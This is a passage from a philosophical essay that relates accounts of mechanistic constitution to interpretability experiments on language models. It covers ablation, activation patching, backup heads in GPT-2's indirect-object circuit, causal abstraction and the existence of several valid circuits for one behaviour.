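Nobody appears to have worked out such an account. Mierau and colleagues have since extended Harbecke's method with their program, but they don't take up the suggestion, and they keep causal and constitutive relations strictly apart. The merged definition would not keep them apart, because its conditions run from an input to a later output, as Mackie's ran from the short circuit to the fire. It would adopt the logical form of Harbecke's account but give up his claim that constitution is not a kind of causation.

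## What ablation and patching show about a network's components

Animal experiments are hard to control fully, because a drug may have side effects and no two rats are quite alike. An artificial neural network avoids most of these problems because it computes its output from its input by fixed arithmetic. An experimenter can run it twice on the same input, change one internal number in the second run, and know that nothing else differed at that point. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that observations of a network are exact and experiments on it perfectly reproducible. Two such runs meet Harbecke's requirement of homogeneity almost by construction. His assumption that a complete mechanism guarantees its phenomenon is also safer here than in neuroscience, since the arithmetic never fails at random. If a test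 for constitution still goes wrong in a network, poor control is not the reason.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks work internally. *Mechanistic?* (2024) traces the name to causal mechanisms, and describes the research as finding the causal mechanisms that lead from a network's input to its output through its intermediate representations. This description is very close to causal betweenness. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense, and cites Craver's 2007 book. Nobody appears to have applied the dispute about constitutive relevance to the field's experiments, but Craver's categories fit them well.

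### Ablation, patching and recording

Most of this research concerns language models. A language model reads a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, its logit. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which consist of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, and later layers read from it.

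Ablation disables a component by overwriting its output, so that the experimenter can see what happens to the model's answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several versions, which differ in the replacement value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text.

Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of a model into another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". The experimenter runs the model on the France prompt and stores the model's activity, then runs it on the Germany prompt but replaces one component's activity with the stored value. If the model now answers "Paris", the component carries information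 that helps to produce the answer.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising inserts activity from a run on the normal ("clean") prompt into a run on an altered ("corrupted") one, and shows which activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts activity from the corrupted run into the clean one, and shows which activity is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Noising is the same operation as resample ablation.

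Researchers also simply record what a component does on chosen inputs. The table matches these techniques to Craver's kinds of experiment.

| Technique | What the experimenter changes | What she observes | Craver's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, or noising | A component's activity, while the input is normal | The answer | Bottom-up (interference) |
| Denoising | A component's activity, while the input is altered | The answer | Bottom-up (stimulation) |
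| Recording | The input | A component's activity | Top-down (activation) |

Millière and Buckner have already made part of this comparison. They liken targeted ablation to the study of brain lesions and connect interventions on networks with Woodward's theory of causation. They also warn against relying on recordings. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does not use it.

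Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activity represents a property of the input. The activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and patching the information in where it does not belong must be able to make the model err. These criteria correspond respectively to a top-down experiment, an inhibition experiment and a stimulation experiment, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't relate them to Craver. All the conditions of matched interlevel experiments (MIE) except matching, three of the four, thus have close counterparts in an account of representation.

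The choice between zero and mean ablation raises the problem of standing conditions again. Suppose a head adds the same amount to the residual stream on every text, and later layers depend on that amount. Zero ablation will damage the model's behaviour, but mean ablation will change nothing, because the head's average output is the same as its normal output. The head resembles the bicycle's bottom bracket, which the movement needs but pedalling doesn't alter. A researcher who uses mean ablation therefore leaves standing conditions out of the mechanism, perhaps without noticing.

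### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was probably the most detailed study of a natural behaviour in a language model at the time. It used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A typical test sentence begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

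They wanted to find a circuit, a subset of the model's components that carries out the task. To test a proposed circuit, they ablated every head outside it and measured how well the model still did the task. Zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, with averages taken over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

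They worked backwards from the answer. First they looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each step they changed the activity on one path only and left the other paths alone. The main part of the circuit works as follows:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before and signal where.
2. Four "S-inhibition" heads pass this signal on, which steers later heads away from "John".
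3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The top-down evidence for the name movers is that they directed an average of 59 per cent of their attention to the correct name on the test sentences. The bottom-up evidence is that changing their direct contribution to the logits sharply reduced the difference between the names' logits. Wang and colleagues also computed what each name mover would write if it attended entirely to a given name. In over 95 per cent of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

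Two other heads instead lower the score of the name they attend to. Whether these "negative name movers" are components depends on the phenomenon being explained. They never help to produce the model's choice of "Mary" over "John", but they are as relevant as any other head to the exact difference between the two names' logits.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference surprisingly fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had taken over. The researchers named the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. The circuit has 26 heads, including these eight.

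They judged the circuit by three criteria, and Harbecke's definition contains something like each of them.

**Faithfulness** measures whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the model's, so it achieved 87 per cent of the model's performance. In Harbecke's terms, the circuit is nearly sufficient when every other head is set to its average activation.

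A head meets the **minimality** criterion if it matters once some other heads are missing. Every head met this criterion, although some changed the result by only about 1 per cent of the original difference. Minimality is a version of non-redundancy that allows for backups.

A circuit meets the **completeness** criterion if it and the whole model still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. Wang and colleagues motivate the criterion with a model that contains two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough. One of them alone would be faithful, but an explanation should include both. Harbecke's second clause serves the same purpose by requiring a list of alternatives that covers every case of the phenomenon. A complete circuit is therefore all the alternatives together, not just one minimally sufficient condition.

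The 26 heads failed the hardest test of completeness. A search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the model left the two up to 3.09 apart, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. A test of faithfulness would not have revealed this, since a smaller circuit without the backups and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit of 26. To find all the alternatives, researchers have to remove the same heads from the circuit and the model and check whether the model compensates in ways the circuit can't.

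### Why a null result does not show irrelevance

The backup heads behave much like the toy system with parts A, B and C, in which removing any one part left the phenomenon intact. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can be indistinguishable by any method that examines components one at a time in the undamaged model. The two can have the same activity, the same influence on the output under small changes, and the same null result when ablated, and differ only after something else has been removed.

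Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three name movers removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. They score the ranking by the probability that a known backup head ranks above a non-backup head, so guessing would score 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

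They also tested the method on eight other models from six families, using heads that continue repeated sequences. Adding the heads it selected improved the circuit more than adding random heads in all eight models. In a harder comparison, adding the selected heads improved the circuit more than adding each model's next-strongest heads of that type in only five models.

Wang and colleagues had found a similar pattern outside the attention heads. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them made the model unable to do the task. Someone who ablated them only one at a time would have concluded that they were irrelevant.

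Compensation can even reverse the apparent sign of an effect. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the indirect-object task in six models of the Pythia family, which range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and saw the same training data in the same order. They ablated the heads that retrieve the correct name and split the result into parts:

H = D − R − B − N

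H is the loss in the final logit difference, and D is the ablated heads' direct contribution to it before ablation. R is the amount recovered because the suppressing heads, which normally lower the correct name's logit, lower it less. B is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs. N is a small correction for the rescaling the model applies before computing the logits.

Craver assumed that experimenters prevent compensation. This is often impossible in an animal, but in a network they can hold the other heads at their values from the undamaged run. Gupta and colleagues did this for selected backup heads, and then for the suppressing heads as well. The table gives their results, in logits, for four of the models. A negative loss means the model did better than before.

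| Model size | Contribution removed (D) | Loss, normal responses | Loss, backups held | Loss, backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 | −0.125 | 0.815 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.675 | 0.905 |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In the two smallest models, removing heads that supplied about 0.8 logits made the answer slightly better, so an ordinary ablation test makes these heads look useless or even harmful. When the other heads can't respond, removing these heads loses nearly all of their contribution.

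Ablation reveals more of a component's contribution in the larger models. At 12 billion parameters, about two thirds of the removed contribution reached the output. Backups do not seem to disappear as models grow, since the fourth column shows that holding them fixed made the result worse by about 0.3. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the responses in larger models are spread over more heads and partly cancel out. One head made up 90 per cent of the helpful response in the model with 1 billion parameters, compared with 34 heads in the largest. This trend comes from a single task, which is not enough to conclude that ablation becomes trustworthy in even larger models.

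All of this is consistent with the regularity account, which never required a component to make a difference by itself. But it counts against treating Craver's bottom-up condition as necessary unless compensation has been blocked. Blocking compensation isn't enough when a second head, like C in the toy system, supplied sufficient support from the start, so the experimenter then has to remove both heads.

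### Whether backups are already at work

It is doubtful that a backup head belongs to the mechanism for the model's normal behaviour if it does nothing until another head fails. The regularity account includes the backup head only if the relevant cases include damaged models, and ordinary use of GPT-2 doesn't involve ablated heads. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. If so, the damaged cases did occur, but only in training.

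Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, reject the premise. They argue that what looks like self-repair is an influence that was present all along. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting this core, Ahmad and colleagues changed its signal in steps and measured how much another unit, r, contributed to the correct verdict at each step:

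E = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core's signal. It is +1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is neutral between true and false, and −1 when the core has the value it would take on the opposite statement. The term "own" is r's contribution when the core is neutral, and the constant γ measures how r responds to the core. If γ is negative, r supports the verdict more as the core supports it less, in which case Ahmad and colleagues call r a counterweight.

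The researchers found roughly straight lines, whereas a unit that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a rise. Each line, fitted at three values of λ, predicted the results at two intermediate values fairly well. Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights.

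Gong and colleagues measured the backup heads' contribution to the logit difference as 0.57 in the undamaged model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. The backup heads therefore seem to have been active before the removal, although Gong and colleagues call them dormant.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that opposition between components is normal. In five of the seven model families they examined, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. When they altered the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. But GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

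If Ahmad and colleagues are right, many backups are components on less controversial grounds. A head that responds to the sentence and affects the answer in every normal run lies causally between the two, whatever would happen after damage. The regularity account can include it without counting damaged models among its cases, provided the phenomenon is the size of the logit difference, not just the choice of name. Ahmad and colleagues tested their larger models on only one task, and three of the ten heads in GPT-2 didn't fit, so some backups may still be dormant in the stronger sense.

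### Values outside the normal range

Ahmad and colleagues use the same scale to criticise ablation itself. If a neuron has the value a on a statement and a′ on the statement's opposite, then setting it to v corresponds to

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint of a and a′, and Δ is a′ − a. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version. The midpoint is 2, so the neutral setting is 2. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, which gives λ = −2. The experimenter meant to remove the signal for "true", but has instead inserted a signal for "false" twice as strong as a false statement would produce. Mean ablation comes out near neutral on average but not for each pair of statements, and resample ablation depends on which other text supplies the value.

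The MIE matching condition excludes such results because the inserted value lies outside the range that normal inputs produce. Inserting an extreme value provides little evidence about what the component does on ordinary text.

Patching automatically satisfies the condition when the experimenter copies everything at one place in the network, since the inserted values all come from a real run. Often, though, she copies only part of it, and the resulting combination can fall outside the model's normal activity. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a geometrical example. Suppose a model's normal activity, plotted on two axes, fills a disc of radius r. A patch combines the horizontal value of the point furthest right with the vertical value of the point at the top. Each value is normal, but the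 combination lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The same happens for nearly every shape of region if one patches enough pairs. In real models, they found that three common methods produced activity outside the normal distribution.

Some of these departures move the activity in directions that don't affect later layers, so they are harmless. Others can activate pathways that the model never uses on natural text. If such a pathway happens to produce the expected answer, the experimenter will take it as confirmation.

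Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how well researchers could detect this. In four language models, they planted extra pathways that stayed silent on every test sentence, then ran about 1.4 million interventions. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful interventions had depended on them.

On a task about "he" and "she", two standard measures of how far patched activity lies from normal activity at the same place did worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway. Those successes tended to lie closer to normal activity than genuine ones. Liu and Chen used a better check. They forced later neurons to stay within the ranges they normally have when the model gives a particular answer, and saw whether the model still gave it. This worked well when the pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but much less reliably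 when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

The danger was greatest for methods that search for an effective intervention, because they select for success regardless of the route that produces it. Distributed alignment search looks for a direction in the network's activity that swaps the answer when it is swapped between two runs. When Liu and Chen used it on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes ran mainly through those pathways.

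The results for unmodified models were less alarming. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carry the information, it still found interventions that changed the verb's agreement with its subject, and about 30 per cent of these depended on abnormal activity later in the computation.

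These results suggest that the matching condition is too narrow, because Craver and colleagues compare only the part's own activity across experiments. In Liu and Chen's models, an intervention can pass that comparison and still work by a route that is inactive whenever the model reads real text. Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample to MIE relied on a similar gap by letting the links of the chain change from one experiment to the next. The remedy is also similar, since what happens between the part and the output has to match as well.

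### Changing the behaviour instead of the input

Baumgartner and Casini's objection that MIE never intervenes on the phenomenon itself also applies to recordings from a network. Replacing "Mary" with "Anna" changes the input sentence, but the model still picks the name that occurs once.

An input that makes the model fail can reveal more of the phenomenon, but it does not change the relation between inputs and outputs. Wang and colleagues predicted from their circuit that the model would struggle if both names occurred twice. When they inserted a sentence that mentioned the correct name again, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent.

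In retraining, the trainer specifies how the model should behave, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights (the numbers that fix how each component responds) until the model behaves that way. This comes closer to Craver's original top-down intervention than anything in the neuroscience of memory, because the experimenter chooses the behaviour of the whole and then looks at what happened to the parts. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that as researchers trained a model further on indirect-object sentences, it became better at making up for the loss of one of the name movers. The researchers suspect that the number of backup heads had grown, but they did not establish this.

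Retraining is also an extremely fat-handed intervention. It changes the behaviour only by changing weights, usually including many unrelated to that behaviour. It therefore can't serve as an ideal intervention, but it might be useful for the No De-Coupling theory, on which nothing can change a phenomenon without changing some of its constituents. A researcher could keep a proposed circuit's activity fixed while retraining everything else. If the model's choice of names still changed, the circuit would not be a complete set of constituents. The 26 heads would probably fail this test, since a late MLP could presumably learn to reverse the answer without any change in the heads' activity.

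### Production, regularity and the choice of parts

Philosophers who write about interpretability mostly describe mechanisms in causal terms. Millière and Buckner contrast mechanistic explanations with those that bring a phenomenon under a general law, and say that interventionism rejects the idea that causation is merely regular succession. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a continuous chain from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps. This favours Craver and colleagues' account of a mechanism as a productive process.

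Circuit research fits less neatly. Claims of faithfulness, minimality and completeness are about which combinations of components are enough for the behaviour and which are redundant. Researchers establish these claims by intervening, but the claims have the form that Harbecke gives to constitution. A circuit study also describes how information passes from head to head, and causal language is natural for that part.

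Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, in which it also matches what each layer computes. They think behavioural faithfulness is not enough. The 87 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported measures only behavioural faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a trained network contains one ideal explanation for other explanations to match.

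Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. They see no reason to treat networks differently from animals, which biologists study as cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which level is the real one. Researchers who try to extract the "features" a model represents find more or fewer depending on their method's settings. Williams and colleagues think this may only show that different divisions serve different purposes, though many regard it as a failure to find the true features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede part of this, since they accept that the best explanation depends on what its user wants to do with it.

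Harbecke's definition can allow a behaviour to have constituents at more than one level. A head and a neuron inside an MLP can both be constituents of the same behaviour, just as a synapse and a receptor can both be constituents of memory. But allowing several levels doesn't help when two different sets of heads, described at the same level, each reproduce the behaviour.

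## When several circuits explain the same behaviour

Interpretability papers usually describe "the" circuit for a behaviour, as if a network had only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit.

### Counting explanations in a tiny network

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, a function that is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. A circuit is any set of neurons and connections that contains a path from input to output. Méloux and colleagues tested a circuit by deleting everything outside it and running it as a separate network. Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer on every validation input.

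They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit. An interpretation assigns every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and a threshold that separates "on" from "off". It is valid if each neuron's activity always falls on the side of the threshold that its gate predicts. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

Some of this variety arises because interpretations can differ only in cases that never occur. In another of their XOR networks, one neuron receives signals from two others. The first signal is on unless both inputs are on, and the second is on only when both inputs are off. On one valid interpretation, the receiving neuron computes OR, and on another, it copies the first signal. The two interpretations differ only when the first signal is off and the second is on. This would require the inputs to be both on and both off, so no input can distinguish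 the interpretations. An experimenter could create the missing case by setting the two neurons directly, but she would learn how the receiving neuron responds to a combination the network never produces.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though Méloux and colleagues had to leave the densest circuits out of the count. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

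These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit only had to give the right answers to be counted. Adding an idle neuron to a working circuit produces another working circuit, which is counted separately. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and search for it in the network. They do this using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one.

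Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate causal abstraction with a task about two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (B₁), then whether the second pair does (B₂), and compares the results. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain activity in a network corresponds to B₁. She gives the network two matching pairs, but replaces that activity with the corresponding activity from a run in which the first pair didn't match. If the network follows the algorithm and she is right about B₁, its answer should change from yes to no.

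The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if all such predictions are correct:

τ(Run(L under i)) = Run(H under ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it. The copying step is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention in this literature. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

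Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR on their first network and found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So this stricter method didn't show which algorithm the network uses or where it is located.

The result depends on which mappings researchers allow. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually transform the activity before looking for variables such as B₁. Most use a linear transformation, such as a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible transformation is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The two most important assumptions are that each layer retains enough information to identify the input, and that for any output, some activity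 in the layer produces it. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough transformation can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer and select activity that makes the network give that answer.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Language models with random weights reached 100 per cent accuracy for an algorithm that solves the indirect-object task.

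Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that naive definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. They keep the permissive definition of implementation because even a contrived mapping gives a researcher control over the network. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases. For example, if a child uses the algorithm above to judge pairs of shapes and faces, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down.

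One of Sutter and colleagues' own results supports this reply. The learned mapping did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. Other mappings in their experiments generalised to unseen inputs of the same kind, so the new cases must differ enough from the training inputs to be a real test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same behaviour. One is underspecification, where the evidence is too thin to tell the explanations apart. For this, the paper proposes restricting the kinds of explanation that researchers may consider. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. In that case, the paper proposes testing the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

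### Several circuits in one language model

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for overdetermination in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. After finding one circuit, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing connections. The first circuit had 1,158 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections and the second had 1,289, and they shared only 96. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every test sentence. The researchers also found a circuit of just three connections, and could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three.

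Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which they describe as largely inactive until something fails. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Removing the first circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 46 per cent, about as good as guessing between the two names, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's connections remained. Either those 96 are crucial, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is silent. In the second case, the circuit shows something GPT-2 can be made to do, but not necessarily how it handles ordinary text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites other evidence of parallel pathways in normal operation, from research on Llama-2 7B in which several circuits wrote the answer at the same time.

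Under a different test, a circuit can be unique. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) copied the activity of sets of attention heads from one sentence to another and measured how often the answer changed to match. They compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random seed. GPT-2 small needed at least three heads, while in each of the other models exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough. All six models were at least 98.9 per cent accurate, so their behaviour did not show how many heads they needed. The number also depends on the success rate required, and some of the five models needed three heads when it was raised to 95 per cent.

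Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found what looks like another case of several circuits explaining the same behaviour. The models correctly answered "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz then copied in the activity of 12 neurons from a run on a simpler question, who the main character is, and the answer changed to "Simba". Tests of all 4,096 subsets of the 12 showed that four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model. In 17 of 28 similar cases across three models, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model had been less confident.

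But these subsets are not alternative mechanisms for the original answer. If disturbing either one is enough to lose "Scar", that answer depended on both. Alternative mechanisms could each sustain the answer alone, so the model would go on answering "Scar" until the experimenter had disturbed both.

### What the accounts of constitution imply

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a simple case of overdetermination, an output that is on whenever unit A or unit B is on. If the normal input switches on both units, a circuit with only A gives the right output, and so does one with only B. Neither circuit is simpler, because swapping the two units leaves the system unchanged.

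The regularity account does not require a choice between the two circuits. The formula for the output is A ∨ B, and both units are constituents because each is an alternative sufficient condition. Switching off one unit at a time refutes both single-unit explanations but not the formula. The circuits conflict only if someone presents each as the whole mechanism.

However, a circuit that passes the usual tests may not be a minimally sufficient condition. Some of the 85 XOR circuits probably contain idle neurons, which would mean they aren't minimal. Harbecke's notion of sufficiency is also stricter than the usual test. A sufficient condition guarantees the phenomenon whatever else happens, but Chen and colleagues tested each circuit with everything else set to zero. If a circuit works only in that case, the sufficient condition has to include nearly all the other connections being set to zero,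 which never happens when GPT-2 runs normally. If the relevant cases are ordinary runs, this condition covers none of them, and Harbecke's second clause excludes it from the list.

The regularity account also doesn't reconcile rival interpretations of one part. "This neuron computes OR" and "this neuron copies its first input" are competing descriptions of the same activity, so they can't both count as alternative conditions.

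If mutual manipulability and its successor are only tests, the same experimental result can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on what constitution is. Suppose a set of heads can do the task alone. This result bears directly on whether the heads form a sufficient condition, but it is weaker evidence that they lie causally between the sentence and the answer, because they might have no effect on the answer while the rest of the model is running. The experimenter needs evidence from an ordinary run to establish betweenness. Several circuits may meet this standard at once, which is compatible with Craver and colleagues' account because they allow a mechanism to have branching chains.

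The No De-Coupling theory (NDC) requires a minimal set of components that nothing can separate from the behaviour. It therefore combines the rival circuits, A and B, into one set, since either can change the output when the other is off. In a language model, that set could be very large. As Chen and colleagues collected 20 circuits, the total number of connections involved kept growing, while fewer and fewer were common to all of them.

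Minimality has the opposite effect. If the final output step is fixed, nothing can change a network's answer without changing the activity in its last layer. That activity meets the coupling requirement by itself, so every earlier part seems redundant, as the car's engine did once the set included the wheels. NDC would then pick out a unique set of parts, but that set would explain very little.

### When one circuit is enough

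Méloux and colleagues consider the view that explanations don't have to be unique if they help people predict and control a system. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Williams and colleagues likewise want to judge ways of dividing up a network by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

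This view is right about many practical purposes. Someone who wants a model to answer "Simba" needs only one group of neurons that produces the change, and can use it even if another group would also work. But someone who wants to prevent a behaviour needs to know all the circuits that can produce it, because disabling one will not help if another can take over. She still doesn't need a unique circuit, but an explanation that mentions only one would mislead her.

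*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines these points sensibly. Researchers choose which questions an explanation should answer, including questions about interventions. Once they have chosen, which explanations answer those questions best is an objective matter. If several do equally well, researchers should report them all.

### What an experimenter may claim

Four kinds of claim about a circuit or its parts require increasing amounts of evidence.

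An experimenter may say that a circuit is **sufficient on these inputs** if it reproduces the behaviour on inputs she did not use to find the circuit. She should report what she did to the rest of the network, because a circuit may work when the other parts are set to zero but fail when they are set to their averages. She should also apply the same method to a network with random weights, to check that it does not find equally good circuits. One successful circuit is enough to establish the claim, but it does not show that the model normally uses the circuit or that the circuit needs all its parts.

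A part is **necessary while backups are intact** if removing it from an otherwise normal network damages the behaviour. Removing it should mean replacing its activity with activity from other real inputs, and removing random parts should do less harm. Yavuz shows why the choice of replacement matters. Setting 12 neurons in a small model to zero reduced its preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. The neurons were a standing condition for answering, with no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

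A part is **non-redundant in some setting** if there is some state of the other parts in which removing it changes the behaviour. This is logically weaker than the previous claim, since the intact network is one such setting, but it needs more evidence when removing the part from the intact network has no effect. The experimenter must then find another setting in which removing it does have an effect, perhaps by removing a backup. The settings should stay close to states the network reaches on real inputs. The direction of patching also matters. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, when a chain needs all its parts, noising finds every one of them but denoising finds only the output. To show that a part is redundant in every setting, the experimenter would have to test them all. That is possible for 12 neurons, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have more than 10⁴³ subsets.

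An experimenter who claims that something is part of the mechanism also has to specify the phenomenon, the range of cases and what she takes constitution to be. On the regularity account, she needs to show that the part belongs to a minimally sufficient condition that covers some of those cases. On the causal betweenness account, she needs to trace its influence from input to output in an ordinary run. On NDC, she needs to try repeatedly, and fail, to change the behaviour without changing the proposed set. Whichever account she accepts, she should try new kinds of input and repeat the search with other reasonable methods. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found under different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable. To claim that a circuit is the only one, she must also rule out its competitors, as He and colleagues did when they checked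 every pair of heads.
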